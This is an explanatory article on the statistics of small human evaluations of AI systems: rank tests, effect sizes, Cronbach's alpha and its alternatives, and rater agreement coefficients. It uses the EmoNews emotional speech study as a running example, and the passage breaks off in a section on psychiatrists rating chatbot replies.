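# Statistics for small human evaluations of AI systems: Mann-Whitney tests, Cohen's d and Cronbach's alpha

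## What a small human evaluation of an AI system consists of

A human evaluation of an AI system is a study in which people judge what the system produces. Researchers use people because automatic scoring works poorly on open-ended text and speech. No program as simple as one that marks arithmetic answers can judge whether a chatbot was pleasant to talk to. Research teams increasingly use other AI models to make such judgments, but human ratings are still the usual standard for checking those models.

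In many human evaluations, a team builds a conversational system, collects only ten or twenty conversations with it and with a rival, has people fill in a short questionnaire, and runs a few standard calculations. Three of these calculations are very common. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the answers to several questions vary together, and researchers use it to justify averaging those questions into one score. The Mann-Whitney test compares two groups of ratings by their order. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the ratings' spread. Matsuura, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) applied all three to twenty spoken conversations about the news in *EmoNews*, which is short enough to follow number by number.

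### Systems, conversations and raters

The simplest study compares a new system with a baseline, which the new system should beat. Ideally the two differ only in the feature under test. If they differ in two features, researchers cannot tell from the ratings which one mattered.

The researchers then collect a conversation sample, the set of dialogues that people will rate. The raters may be the people who held the conversations or outsiders who read transcripts or listen to recordings. Each person may use one system or both. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), 14 healthcare professionals tried two ways of querying a database in ordinary language, single questions and a back-and-forth dialogue, and the analysis used the difference between each person's two scores. If a different group of people had used each interface, the scores could not have been paired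 this way and would have needed a different analysis.

Readers need both the number of conversations and the number of raters to know how much evidence a study has, because twenty conversations can come from twenty people or from two.

### Items, response options and scale scores

An item is one statement or question on the questionnaire, such as "The system was helpful." The rater picks one of several response options, often five, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). Rensis Likert introduced this format in 1932 to measure attitudes. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, reserve the term "Likert scale" for a set of related items whose scores a researcher adds up or averages to get a scale score, though people often use it for a single five-point item. In their usage, a five-item scale has five statements, while a five-point item is a single statement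 with five possible answers.

Several items are preferable to one for two reasons. People misread statements or hesitate between options, so any single answer contains a good deal of error, some of which averages out over several answers. A quality like trust or engagement also has several aspects, and one statement rarely covers them all. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items per scale, each with a single idea and five to nine response options.

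Ratings on a single item are ordinal data, which means that their order is meaningful but the steps between them may not be equal. The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may reflect a larger or smaller change of opinion than the step from "disagree" to "neutral". On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps are equal differences. Averages depend on equal steps. A system with ratings of 1 and 5 has the same mean as a system with ratings of 3 and 3, but the two are equal on average only if the distance from 1 to 3 matches the distance from 3 to 5. Methodologists have argued for decades about how much this matters in practice. Schrum and colleagues are cautious about single items, for which they prefer the median to the mean, but they accept the more common view that a sum over several items is close enough to interval data to be treated as such. Some outcomes,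 such as the number of turns in a conversation, avoid this problem because they are counts, and twelve turns are twice as many as six.

### Why the samples are small

Evaluations with live interaction are slow because each participant has to talk with the system before filling in the questionnaire, whereas someone rating finished texts can get through many of them in the same time. If the system is a prototype, a researcher often has to be present as well.

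Expert raters add to the expense. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare figure for what skilled judgment costs. At least two academics coded how each of 41 research papers described its human raters, with discussion and a third reader where they disagreed. The staff time cost about €6,300, a little over €150 per paper. Rating a conversation is quicker than coding a paper, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it helps explain why a team paying for a doctor's or lawyer's time settles for few ratings. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a review of published studies, found that 64% of the evaluations by medical professionals used 50 queries or fewer, and that the most common number of expert raters was two. In *Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets*,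 ten people, eight of them clinicians, rated nine leaflets on the after-effects of intensive care. The paper advises caution in comparing the prompts because each had produced so few texts.

Habit probably influences sample size too. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine examined every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Samples ranged from 1 to 916,000 participants, and the most common size was 12. Caine proposed these figures as "local standards", a guide to what a research community accepts. A researcher who follows such a guide will recruit about as many people as earlier researchers did, whether or not that number suits the question.

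### P-values, power and confidence intervals

Suppose ten people each try two chatbots and say which they prefer, and eight choose the newer one. People in general may prefer the newer chatbot, or the result may be due to luck.

The standard procedure starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. Here, that means each person's choice is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one the researchers observed. If you toss ten fair coins, at least eight land the same way about 11% of the time, so a result of eight out of ten has p = .11. Researchers fix a significance threshold beforehand, nearly always .05, and count a result as significant only if p falls below it. Eight out of ten is therefore not significant, but nine out of ten would be, with p = .02.

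A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. A threshold of .05 limits false positives to one in twenty of the studies in which the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the two chatbots are equally good, so p = .02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that they are.

Power is the probability that the test gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. Suppose 75% of all users prefer the new chatbot. A study of ten people reaches significance only if at least nine prefer the same chatbot, which happens in 24% of such studies. The other 76% would miss a fairly strong preference. With thirty people, the power rises to 80%. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers commonly aim for this level.

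A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If eight of ten users prefer the new chatbot, the interval for the share of all users who prefer it runs from about 44% to 97%. This is more informative than "not significant" because it shows that the data are compatible with both an even split and near-unanimous preference for the new chatbot.

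A team can do the power calculation before it recruits anyone. In *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's communication style affects its users, the researchers expected values of Cohen's d between 0.25 and 0.40, based on earlier work. They calculated that they would need about 64 people per group to detect a d of 0.50 and about 170 to 180 to detect a d of 0.30, and they ended up with 470 participants in three groups. This sample is much larger than ten conversations per system because the researchers decided in advance how small a difference the study should be able to detect.

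### The EmoNews study

Matsuura and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wanted a spoken news assistant whose tone of voice suits the news, such as a sad tone for a deadly earthquake. In both of their systems, a speech recognizer (Whisper Large) turns the user's speech into text, the software retrieves the most relevant article from a news database, and a small language model (LLaMA 3.2, one billion parameters) writes the reply. A speech synthesizer then reads it aloud.

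In the proposed system, a classifier labels the reply as neutral, happy, sad, angry or surprised and passes the label to PromptTTS, a synthesizer that can vary its delivery on instruction. The baseline has no classifier and uses a different synthesizer, VITS, which speaks in one default tone. The systems therefore differ both in whether they match emotion to content and in which synthesizer they use. However, Matsuura and colleagues compared the synthesizers in a preliminary analysis and found PromptTTS about as good as VITS on automatic measures of sound quality and intelligibility.

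Matsuura and colleagues collected 20 conversations, ten with each system, and hid the emotion labels from the interface to avoid bias. The questionnaire had seven items with five response options each. The first four items were separate outcomes. The last three measured engagement: favorable feelings toward the system, a sense of familiarity with it, and whether it seemed to understand the mood. Cronbach's alpha for these three was .860, which the researchers took as "substantial reliability", and they averaged the items into one engagement score. They also counted the turns in each conversation as a further sign of engagement. This gave six outcomes: four ordinal items, one scale score and one count.

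For every outcome, they ran a Mann-Whitney test with a significance threshold of .05, citing "the small sample size", and calculated Cohen's d. With ten conversations per system, there are 100 ways to pair one conversation from each. The test statistic, U, is the number of these pairs in which a given system has the higher value, with ties counting as one half. A U near 50 means neither system tended to have higher values, and a U near 0 or 100 means one of them nearly always did.

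| Outcome | Measured by | U | p | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG evaluation (use of retrieved news) | 1 item | 42.5 | .580 | 0.301 |
| Task achievement 1 (usefulness) | 1 item | 42.0 | .558 | 0.206 |
| Task achievement 2 (consistency of responses) | 1 item | 51.0 | .968 | 0.070 |
| Speech emotion appropriateness | 1 item | 1.5 | < .001 | 3.070 |
| Engagement | mean of 3 items | 27.5 | .090 | 0.824 |
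| Number of turns | count | 26.5 | .073 | 0.831 |

Only the fourth row is significant. On that item the proposed system averaged 4.1 and the baseline 1.7. The item combines two questions, whether the system varied its emotional tone and whether it adapted its responses to the mood, so a rater who agreed with only one had no good answer. In the paper's text, the first item is about the relevance of the retrieved news and the second is about helpfulness, but the printed questionnaire reverses them. This matters little because neither row shows much of a difference.

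A more serious gap is that Matsuura and colleagues do not state how many people rated the conversations. The raters were presumably the people who held the conversations, since the engagement items refer to "the one you were talking to". It is also unclear from the paper whether the same people used both systems.

In their discussion, Matsuura and colleagues acknowledge that engagement and the number of turns showed no significant difference. They note that both had large effect sizes, and take this to suggest that emotional control may make conversations more engaging. The average engagement score was only moderate, around 3, which they say is perhaps because the voice switched abruptly from one emotion to another. They are more definite in the abstract, where they write that the new system "outperformed a baseline system in terms of the emotion regulation and engagement". In the conclusion,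 they credit the design with "improving emotion appropriateness and engagement without compromising task performance". The claim about task performance corresponds to the first three rows of the table, where p lies between .558 and .968.

### How common such studies are

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) made the widest count in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. They had language models read 14,171 papers from four conferences and narrowed these down to 3,334 on natural language generation, the production of text by machine. Between 2020 and 2025, the share with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share using AI judges, language models that rate other models' output, rose from almost nothing to 46%. The extraction seems reliable enough to show a trend, because on 110 papers that people also read, the models' final answer on whether there was a human evaluation matched theirs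 90% of the time.

The data do not fit well with the idea that AI judges are replacing human evaluators. Once Yang and colleagues accounted for year, venue and task, papers with an AI judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to include a human evaluation. Papers on dialogue were also somewhat more likely than the rest to include one. The number of studies with a human evaluation can also rise while their share falls. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, assembled a separate collection of papers on long-form text, and their counts give the same 43% for 2025. In that collection, the number of papers with a human evaluation rose from 573 in 2024 to 872 in 2025, but the total number of papers grew faster.

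Mei and colleagues also read 284 of these papers in full to see what the researchers had reported. The median evaluation had three raters and 170 rated samples, and the smallest had ten samples, so EmoNews, with twenty conversations, is near the bottom of the range. The comparison is a little unfair because many of those samples were single texts that a rater could read in a minute. About 23% of the papers left out the number of raters, as EmoNews does. Only 9% gave a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval for the human ratings, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The coders were lenient and gave credit for any mention of a detail, however thin. Power analysis also seems rare in human-computer interaction, where Ortloff and colleagues cite a count of 5 in 519 experimental CHI papers that had used one.

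In an audit of 2,667 rating and labeling tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that researchers consistently described the work in less detail when people evaluated a model than when people built a dataset. Researchers evaluating models more often left out how they had recruited, trained and paid their raters.

Complaints about questionnaires predate the current chatbots. Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers from the 2016 to 2019 meetings of a leading conference on human-robot interaction and found only 3 that had both designed and tested their Likert scales properly. This low figure depends on a demanding standard. A paper could fail because it had fewer than four items in a scale, because it did not report Cronbach's alpha, or because it ran a test without checking the test's assumptions. More than half of the papers made this last mistake. The engagement score in EmoNews would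 fail because it has only three items. Schrum and colleagues added that they had not refuted any paper's conclusions, and they admitted to the same lapses in their own earlier work.

None of these surveys counted how often researchers combine Cronbach's alpha, a rank test and an effect size on a small sample, but examples are easy to find. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* lists several medical studies that used Mann-Whitney tests, two of which chose the test because their data were not normally distributed. The clinical database study with 14 professionals checked for normality because the sample was small, ran rank tests on every measure and reported a version of Cohen's d for paired scores. *MAIA* (2026), a study of AI agents that help people commission artwork, used Cronbach's alpha and a rank test for paired scores to analyze 16 participants' answers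 to seven-point items. *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025) used a three-item scale, as EmoNews did, and reported an alpha of .911 for its own system and .817 for the baseline. *Empathic Prompting* (2025), which had the smallest sample of these examples, calculated alpha for several scales from five people's answers and warned that estimates from so few could be unstable.

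## Cronbach's alpha: whether several questions can be averaged into one score

Matsuura and colleagues averaged three engagement items into one score because Cronbach's alpha for the three was .860. An alpha that high supports averaging as a way to partly cancel out random errors in single answers. It is much weaker evidence that the average measures engagement, though many researchers treat it as sufficient reason to average. An alpha from twenty conversations is also imprecise.

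### How the formula works

Suppose a person could repeat the same conversation and questionnaire many times, with no memory of the earlier rounds. Their scores would vary a little for reasons unrelated to the system, such as misreading a statement. In psychological measurement, the person's true score is the average over endless repetitions, and error is the difference between an observed score and that average. The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. Reliability is the proportion of the variance in people's observed scores that comes from differences in their true scores.

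Nobody can repeat a conversation this way. The idea behind alpha is to treat the items of one questionnaire as repetitions of each other.

Suppose each answer is the sum of a part common to all k items and its own error, and the errors are unrelated. Two items then vary together only because of the common part, so their covariance (their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations) equals the variance of that part. Adding up k items multiplies the common part by k and its variance by k², so the reliable variance of the total is k² times the average covariance.

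The average covariance is easy to find, because the variance of a total equals the item variances plus the covariances of all k(k − 1) ordered pairs of items. Subtract the item variances from the variance of the total, divide by k(k − 1), multiply by k², and divide by the variance of the total. The result is:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total)

If the items are unrelated, the fraction on the right is 1 and alpha is 0. If they are identical, alpha is 1. Alpha is negative when items tend to move in opposite directions. *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* (Sijtsma, 2009) notes that this sometimes happens because a researcher forgot to reverse the scores of negatively worded items. Alpha is the same whether the item scores are summed or averaged.

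If three items each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of .67 with each other, the item variances add up to 3 and the six ordered pairs add 6 × .67 = 4.02, so the total score has a variance of 7.02. Alpha is then 3/2 × (1 − 3/7.02) = .86. This is the EmoNews figure, so if its three engagement items had equal variances, their average correlation was about .67.

With ten items that correlate at only .30, the item variances add up to 10 and the ninety ordered pairs add 27, for a total of 37. Alpha is then (10/9) × (1 − 10/37) = .81, whereas three items with the same correlation would have an alpha of .56. The longer questionnaire does produce a steadier average, so the higher figure is correct as a measure of reliability. It misleads only if someone reads it as a measure of how closely the items are related. *What Is Coefficient Alpha?* (Cortina, 1993) makes the same point with hypothetical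 tests of different lengths.

Cronbach's alpha is older than the 1951 article by Lee Cronbach that gave it its name. As Sijtsma recounts, Kuder and Richardson published a version for right-or-wrong items in 1937, and Guttman derived the general form in 1945 as one of six lower bounds to reliability. Cronbach's article credited earlier work at length, but the coefficient was named after him because he explained its properties so well.

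### What happens when the assumptions fail

*Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here* (McNeish, 2017) lists four assumptions behind alpha: all items reflect one common factor, they reflect it equally strongly, their errors are unrelated, and the answers are continuous and normally distributed. Five-point items break the last assumption because their answers aren't continuous. The equal-strength assumption rarely holds either, because some questions measure the common factor better than others.

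An item's loading is how strongly it relates to the common factor. When loadings differ, alpha is lower than the true reliability, but the gap is often tiny. With loadings of .9, .8 and .7, both round to .84. With loadings of .9, .9 and .3, alpha is .71 and the reliability is .77. McNeish cites a simulation in which alpha was in the mid .50s when the true reliability was .70, and adds that the problem is worst for scales with few items.

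Related errors usually make alpha too high instead. Suppose that .20 of the .67 correlation in the three-item example came from something other than engagement, such as how cheerful each person felt that day. Alpha would still be .86, but engagement would account for only 60% of the variance in the total. This is plausible in short questionnaires. The EmoNews engagement items come one after another, share the format "Did you feel" or "Did you have", and two of them end with "the one you were talking to". Someone who answers quickly may give all three the same number.

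Guttman proved that alpha cannot exceed the reliability if the questions' errors are uncorrelated. Researchers sometimes cite this proof to defend alpha as a cautious estimate, but alpha can overstate the reliability when the errors are correlated.

### Omega and ordinal alpha

McDonald's omega drops the requirement of equal loadings. A researcher first fits a factor model, which estimates each item's loading and error variance, and then calculates:

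omega = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

For the loadings of .9, .9 and .3, this is 4.41/(4.41 + 1.29) = .77, the correct reliability. McNeish recommends replacing alpha with omega or one of several other measures, and shows that criticism of alpha had changed practice little. Of 118 articles on reliability of this kind in three leading psychology journals from 2014 to 2016, 109 reported only alpha.

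Alpha still has defenders. Savalei and Reise (2019), in *Don't Forget the Model in Your Model-based Reliability Coefficients*, replied to McNeish that the proposed replacements depend on a statistical model that the researcher has to choose. Omega itself comes in several versions, as the title *Your Coefficient Alpha Is Probably Wrong, but Which Coefficient Omega Is Right?* suggests, and a version that does not fit the scale's structure can be as misleading as alpha. Sijtsma's 2009 article was among the harshest on alpha, but in 2021 he and Julius Pfadt argued in Psychometrika's *Revisiting Cronbach's Alpha* collection that a lower bound is useful because it protects researchers from overrating their scales.

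The dispute hardly matters for a study like EmoNews. With three items, a one-factor model has three loadings to estimate from three correlations, so it can nearly always reproduce the data exactly, and a good fit is no evidence that there is one factor. Omega would also be close to alpha. Even if two of the engagement items correlated .95 with each other and each correlated only .53 with the third, the average correlation would still be .67 and alpha .86, and omega would be .89.

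In 2009, Sijtsma preferred the greatest lower bound to alpha. This bound is the smallest reliability compatible with the observed covariances. In data from 828 people who answered eight items about coping with the smell of a nearby factory, alpha was .778 and the greatest lower bound was .852. But Sijtsma warns that the bound can be seriously too high in samples below about 1,000, so it is unsuitable for twenty conversations.

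Ordinal alpha corrects for the coarse response options. It assumes that people's opinions on each question are continuous and normally distributed, and that each person rounds their opinion to one of five options. Rounding weakens the correlations between questions. In the extreme case of yes-or-no items with evenly split answers, an underlying correlation of .67 becomes an observed correlation of .47, and the alpha of three such items falls from .86 to .72. Rounding to five options weakens correlations much less. Researchers calculate ordinal alpha by estimating the correlations between the underlying opinions and putting them into the usual formula.

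The result describes a score based on unrounded answers, which researchers don't have. They average the rounded answers, and the rounding is part of the error in that average. Estimating the underlying correlations also takes a lot of data. Two five-point items have 25 possible combinations of answers, so twenty conversations would leave at least five of them empty.

### What a high alpha leaves open

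Alpha doesn't show whether the items measure one thing, although people most often misread it that way. In Sijtsma's invented examples, six items that all reflect a single factor can have an alpha anywhere from .20 to .90, depending on how strongly they reflect it. Sijtsma also built three six-item tests, one with a single factor, one with two unrelated groups of three items and one with three unrelated pairs, and all three had an alpha of .533. The formula contains only the sum of the covariances, so alpha is the same whether that sum is spread evenly or concentrated in a few pairs. Panayides, in *Coefficient Alpha*, found high alphas in real multidimensional tests with enough items.

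Alpha can be high even when one item does not fit with the rest. *ConvScale* (Qin, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI interviewer, may contain a small example. Eighteen people answered a ten-item questionnaire on self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with difficulties. Alpha was .849, which suggests that the ten items belonged together, but in a factor analysis the ninth item shared less than 1% of its variance with the common factor. This could be chance, because 18 people are too few for a stable factor analysis and the ninth item reads much like the eighth, which did fit.

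Items can also measure the wrong thing consistently. A questionnaire meant to measure trust might mostly measure whether people liked the voice. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from another team's work on the personality of language models. The models' answers about themselves formed five highly reliable factors, but these generally failed to predict how the models behaved according to human observers. Checking a scale's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to, takes outside evidence, such as whether people who score higher on engagement go on talking for longer.

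Some scores do not need consistent items. A team might define the quality of a booking assistant as a combination of speed, accuracy and politeness. These need not be correlated, and dropping politeness because it lowered alpha would change what the score means. Sijtsma (2015) argues in *Delimiting coefficient alpha from internal consistency and unidimensionality* that items should be consistent only if the theory of what they measure implies it. For the three engagement items in EmoNews, such a theory would have to explain why someone who finds a news assistant familiar should also think it understands moods.

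Alpha also does not show that raters agree with each other. Suppose two people rate the same conversation on three items, and one answers 5, 5, 5 while the other answers 1, 1, 1. If this pattern holds throughout the study, alpha is 1 because each person's three answers always match, even though the two people disagree as much as the response options allow. Measuring agreement requires a different coefficient, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is not a version of Cronbach's despite the shared name.

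*Starting at the Beginning*, an introduction to alpha, rejects two more myths. A higher alpha is not always better, because the easiest way to raise it is to ask almost the same question several times ("The system was pleasant", "The system was nice"), which narrows what the scale covers. Alpha is also not a fixed property of a questionnaire, so a good value in one study does not necessarily carry over to the next.

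A questionnaire's alpha can change with what people use it to rate. Dregger and colleagues asked 135 people to describe a chatbot with a short form of the BFI-2, a questionnaire that psychologists developed to measure human personality. The alphas ranged from .25 for extraversion to .53 for openness. Matsuura and colleagues followed good practice by basing their engagement items on an existing questionnaire for dialogue systems, but those items may be less reliable for conversations about the news than they were in earlier research.

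### Where the .70 threshold comes from

Researchers often call a scale acceptable if alpha is at least .70, usually citing Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. In the 1978 edition, Nunnally wrote that a reliability of .70 was enough for early research, when it makes sense to save time before investing in a better instrument. Nunnally suggested about .80 for basic research and at least .90 for decisions about individual people. In the 1967 edition, Nunnally had accepted .50 or .60 for early research. These thresholds depended on how much error was tolerable for each purpose, but later researchers applied .70 regardless of purpose.

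Measurement error widens the spread of scores, which makes a difference between two systems look smaller relative to that spread. The apparent difference shrinks gradually as reliability falls, with no sudden change at .70. A true difference of one standard deviation would appear as .93 standard deviations at a reliability of .86, .84 at .70 and .83 at .69.

However, a threshold gives researchers a reason to get their alpha up to it. If three items have an alpha of .66 and dropping one raises it to .71, a team can report the two-item scale and never mention the third item. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* (Hussey and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 alphas from general psychology journals, 89,000 from research on work and organizations, and 67,000 from a database of psychological tests. It found more values at .70 than justifiable measurement practices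 can explain.

They call adjusting a scale until it passes "α-hacking". Journals' reluctance to publish scales below the threshold could also produce an excess of values there, and the overall distribution cannot show which papers are responsible. The EmoNews value of .860 is well above .70, so the finding gives no particular reason to doubt it. The finding does give a reason to distrust .70 as a sign of quality, because researchers or journals selected some of the values at the threshold for reaching it.

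A very low alpha is a useful warning that people do not answer the items as a set. Researchers can legitimately drop or rewrite weak items if they say so and check the new version on new people. In the second of their three experiments, with 88 participants, Dregger and colleagues found alphas ranging from .22 for assertiveness to .97 for flexibility among the narrower traits that make up a chatbot's personality. This difference is far too large to be luck, because even if the assertiveness scale had only two items, the fewest possible, a 95% interval around .22 would end at about .49. The researchers rewrote all the assertiveness items before the next experiment and reported doing so.

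### Alpha from twenty conversations, or from five

An alpha calculated from a sample is an estimate, and it needs a confidence interval as much as a mean does. The standard interval uses the F distribution, which describes how the ratio of two variance estimates varies from sample to sample. With n conversations and k items:

lower limit = 1 − (1 − alpha) × F(.975)

upper limit = 1 − (1 − alpha) × F(.025)

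Here F(.975) and F(.025) are the values that cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the F distribution with n − 1 and (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, which determine its shape.

For EmoNews, n is 20 and k is 3, so the degrees of freedom are 19 and 38, and the two F values are about 2.11 and 0.43. Multiplying each by 1 − .86 = .14 gives .30 and .06, and subtracting these from 1 gives an interval from about .70 to .94. Error would account for about 30% of the variance in the engagement score at the lower end and about 6% at the upper end. The paper's description, "substantial reliability", fits only part of that range. With 100 conversations and the same alpha, the interval would run from about .80 to .90.

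The calculation assumes that the twenty conversations are independent observations. If some people rated several of them, which the paper does not rule out, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

*Empathic Prompting* is more informative here because it reports its intervals. Five people, all psychologists or researchers from the developers' lab, talked for five minutes with a chatbot that received information about their facial expressions. They then filled in five scales.

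| Scale | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | .647 | −.119 to .958 |
| Perceived empathy | .727 | .136 to .968 |
| Likeability | .771 | .146 to .973 |
| Perceived intelligence | .789 | .215 to .976 |
| Perceived safety | .477 | −1.641 to .942 |

The paper says the likeability and perceived intelligence scales have good coherence, and attributes the low alpha for safety partly to its three rather different items. That may be right, but the intervals overlap almost completely, so the scales may not differ in coherence. The five people's answers could come from a nearly perfect safety scale or from one whose items contradict each other.

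Qin and colleagues also report intervals, and these affect a main result. The 18 participants filled in the self-efficacy questionnaire either before or after an AI system interviewed them on the same ten topics and scored their replies. Alpha was .849 for the questionnaire (interval .700 to .933) and .598 for the AI's scores (interval .222 to .815). The AI's scores look less consistent, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

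### How pooling two systems can create consistency

The twenty conversations behind the EmoNews alpha came from two different systems. If one system gets higher ratings on every item, the items will correlate across the pooled data even if they are uncorrelated within each system.

Suppose three items measure loudness, speed and politeness, each with a variance of 1, and are uncorrelated among users of the same system. The new system scores two standard deviations higher than the baseline on all three. Pooling equal numbers of conversations from the two systems adds 1 to each item's variance, because each system's mean lies one standard deviation from the overall mean. It also adds 1 to each covariance, because the three items shift together. The item variances then sum to 6, and the covariances across the six ordered pairs add another 6, so the total score has a variance of 12 and alpha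 is 3/2 × (1 − 6/12) = .75. A researcher could report acceptable consistency even though the items are correlated only because one system scored higher on all of them.

The pooled figure is defensible if the new system really is more engaging, because the shift is then a true difference in engagement and belongs in the reliable variance. But the scale's consistency then depends partly on the experiment's result, so it is not independent evidence that the items belong together.

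Published figures are often enough to estimate how much pooling mattered. The error in the scores stays the same when the comparison is restricted to one condition, while the variance around it shrinks. If all items shifted equally:

alpha within conditions = 1 − (1 − pooled alpha) / (share of score variance within conditions)

If some items shifted more than others, the alpha within conditions is higher than this.

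Matsuura and colleagues don't report alpha for each system separately, but they do report that the systems' engagement scores differed by a Cohen's d of 0.824. With ten conversations per system, that difference accounts for about 16% of the variance in the scores. The formula then gives an alpha of .83 instead of .86, so pooling is not a serious problem for the engagement score. The .83 is an average, however, and alpha could still differ between the two systems.

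In the second experiment by Dregger and colleagues, participants watched a video of a chatbot that was helpful, moderately helpful or unhelpful, or that had no assigned personality. The researchers then calculated alphas for the traits they had manipulated. Differences between conditions accounted for more than half of the variance in each trait's scores.

| Scale | Pooled alpha | Variance between conditions | Implied alpha within conditions |
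|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNews: engagement | .86 | 16% | .83 |
| Dregger and colleagues: informativeness | .83 | 63% | .54 |
| Dregger and colleagues: helpfulness | .89 | 54% | .76 |
| Dregger and colleagues: professionalism | .90 | 60% | .75 |
| Dregger and colleagues: interaction quality | .93 | 60% | .82 |

Comparisons across their experiments give mixed evidence on whether manipulating a trait raises the alpha of its scale. The overall scale for service orientation had an alpha of .97 in the second experiment, which manipulated service orientation, and .88 in the first, which manipulated humor, though the two versions used different items. The humor scale had a lower alpha in the experiment that manipulated humor (.84) than in the other two (more than .90). Dregger and colleagues suggest that alphas in the second experiment may also have been high because participants could skip items they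 thought unsuitable for a machine. Reporting alpha separately for each condition would help to settle the question and is easy to do. The study of a conversational system for construction workers reported it for both of its systems.

### The mood item in EmoNews

The more serious problem with the EmoNews engagement score is the wording of its third item, which asks whether the system "understood the mood of contexts". The new system differs from the baseline mainly by matching its tone to the mood of the news, and the questionnaire already has a separate item on this feature. The engagement score therefore partly re-measures whether the feature worked.

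The overlap could produce a difference in engagement scores even if nobody was more engaged. On the separate item, the new system averaged 2.4 points more than the baseline. If the third engagement item had the same gap and the other two had none, the engagement score would be 0.8 points higher for the new system. Alpha can't show whether this happened. People who like a voice may well credit it with understanding the mood, so the third item could correlate strongly with the other two and help produce the .860.

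The same item could be suitable in a study of response speed, which doesn't test how well the system understands mood. In EmoNews, the first two items, about favorable feelings and familiarity, are a fairer test of engagement. If they correlate at .67, their alpha is .80, so leaving out the third would reduce reliability only slightly. Matsuura and colleagues test only the average of all three, so readers cannot tell how much of the engagement difference comes from the question about mood.

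## Rater agreement and the number of independent observations

Cronbach's alpha can be 1 even when one rater answers 5, 5, 5 to three questions about a conversation and another answers 1, 1, 1. Their average of 3 describes neither opinion. Ratings also carry less information when they depend heavily on the rater. If one person gives every conversation a 5, more ratings from that person add almost nothing to what researchers know about the system.

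Matsuura and colleagues report no measure of agreement for EmoNews. They probably could not have calculated one, because each conversation seems to have had only one rater.

### Three coefficients of agreement

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that lies between groups rather than within them. When researchers use it to measure agreement, the groups are conversations. If raters agree, most of the variance comes from some conversations being better than others.

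Suppose Ann rates three conversations 3, 4 and 5, and Ben rates the same three 1, 2 and 3. Ben is harsher, but they agree on which conversations are better and by how much. The consistency version of the coefficient ignores Ben's harshness and equals 1. The absolute-agreement version counts it as disagreement:

absolute agreement = conversation variance / (conversation variance + rater variance + error variance)

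The conversations' averages (2, 3 and 4) have a variance of 1, the raters' averages (4 and 2) have a variance of 2, and there is no other error, so absolute agreement is 1/(1 + 2), or .33. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) uses both versions to compare AI judges with three human experts. It first averages each judge's scores over 1,000 conversations, so its coefficients describe agreement on which language models are better overall. The judges could still disagree about many individual replies.

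Researchers also have to choose whether to report the reliability of one rater or of the average of k raters. Papers often label these ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k). If r is the coefficient for one rater, the coefficient for the average is k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). The average is more reliable when r is between 0 and 1, so readers can't interpret "an ICC of .53" unless the paper says which coefficient it is.

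Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort things into categories. Chance agreement is how often their ratings would match if each kept using the categories in the same proportions but assigned them at random. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Unweighted kappa counts all disagreements equally, whether two raters give 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close, so it suits ordinal ratings better.

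Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of matches:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from all the raters' pooled ratings. This coefficient works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or numbers.

The coefficients can differ a lot on the same data. Suppose one rater gives ten conversations a 5 and the other gives all ten a 1.

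| Coefficient | Raters | Ratings | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | two or more, who normally all rate the same conversations | numbers with equal steps | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | two | categories, or ordered options with weights | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more, with gaps allowed | categories, ranks or numbers | −.90 |

When one rater gives only 5s and the other gives only 1s, they never agree. Kappa is 0 because the agreement expected by chance from two such raters is also zero. Krippendorff's alpha is negative because its chance agreement is based on the pooled ratings, which are half 5s and half 1s, so random pairs would match almost half the time.

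### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Training and a shared scoring guide do not guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental-health problems and collected one reply to each message from each of four language models. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 replies on eight five-point items, without knowing which model wrote each one. Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together and discussing practice ratings.

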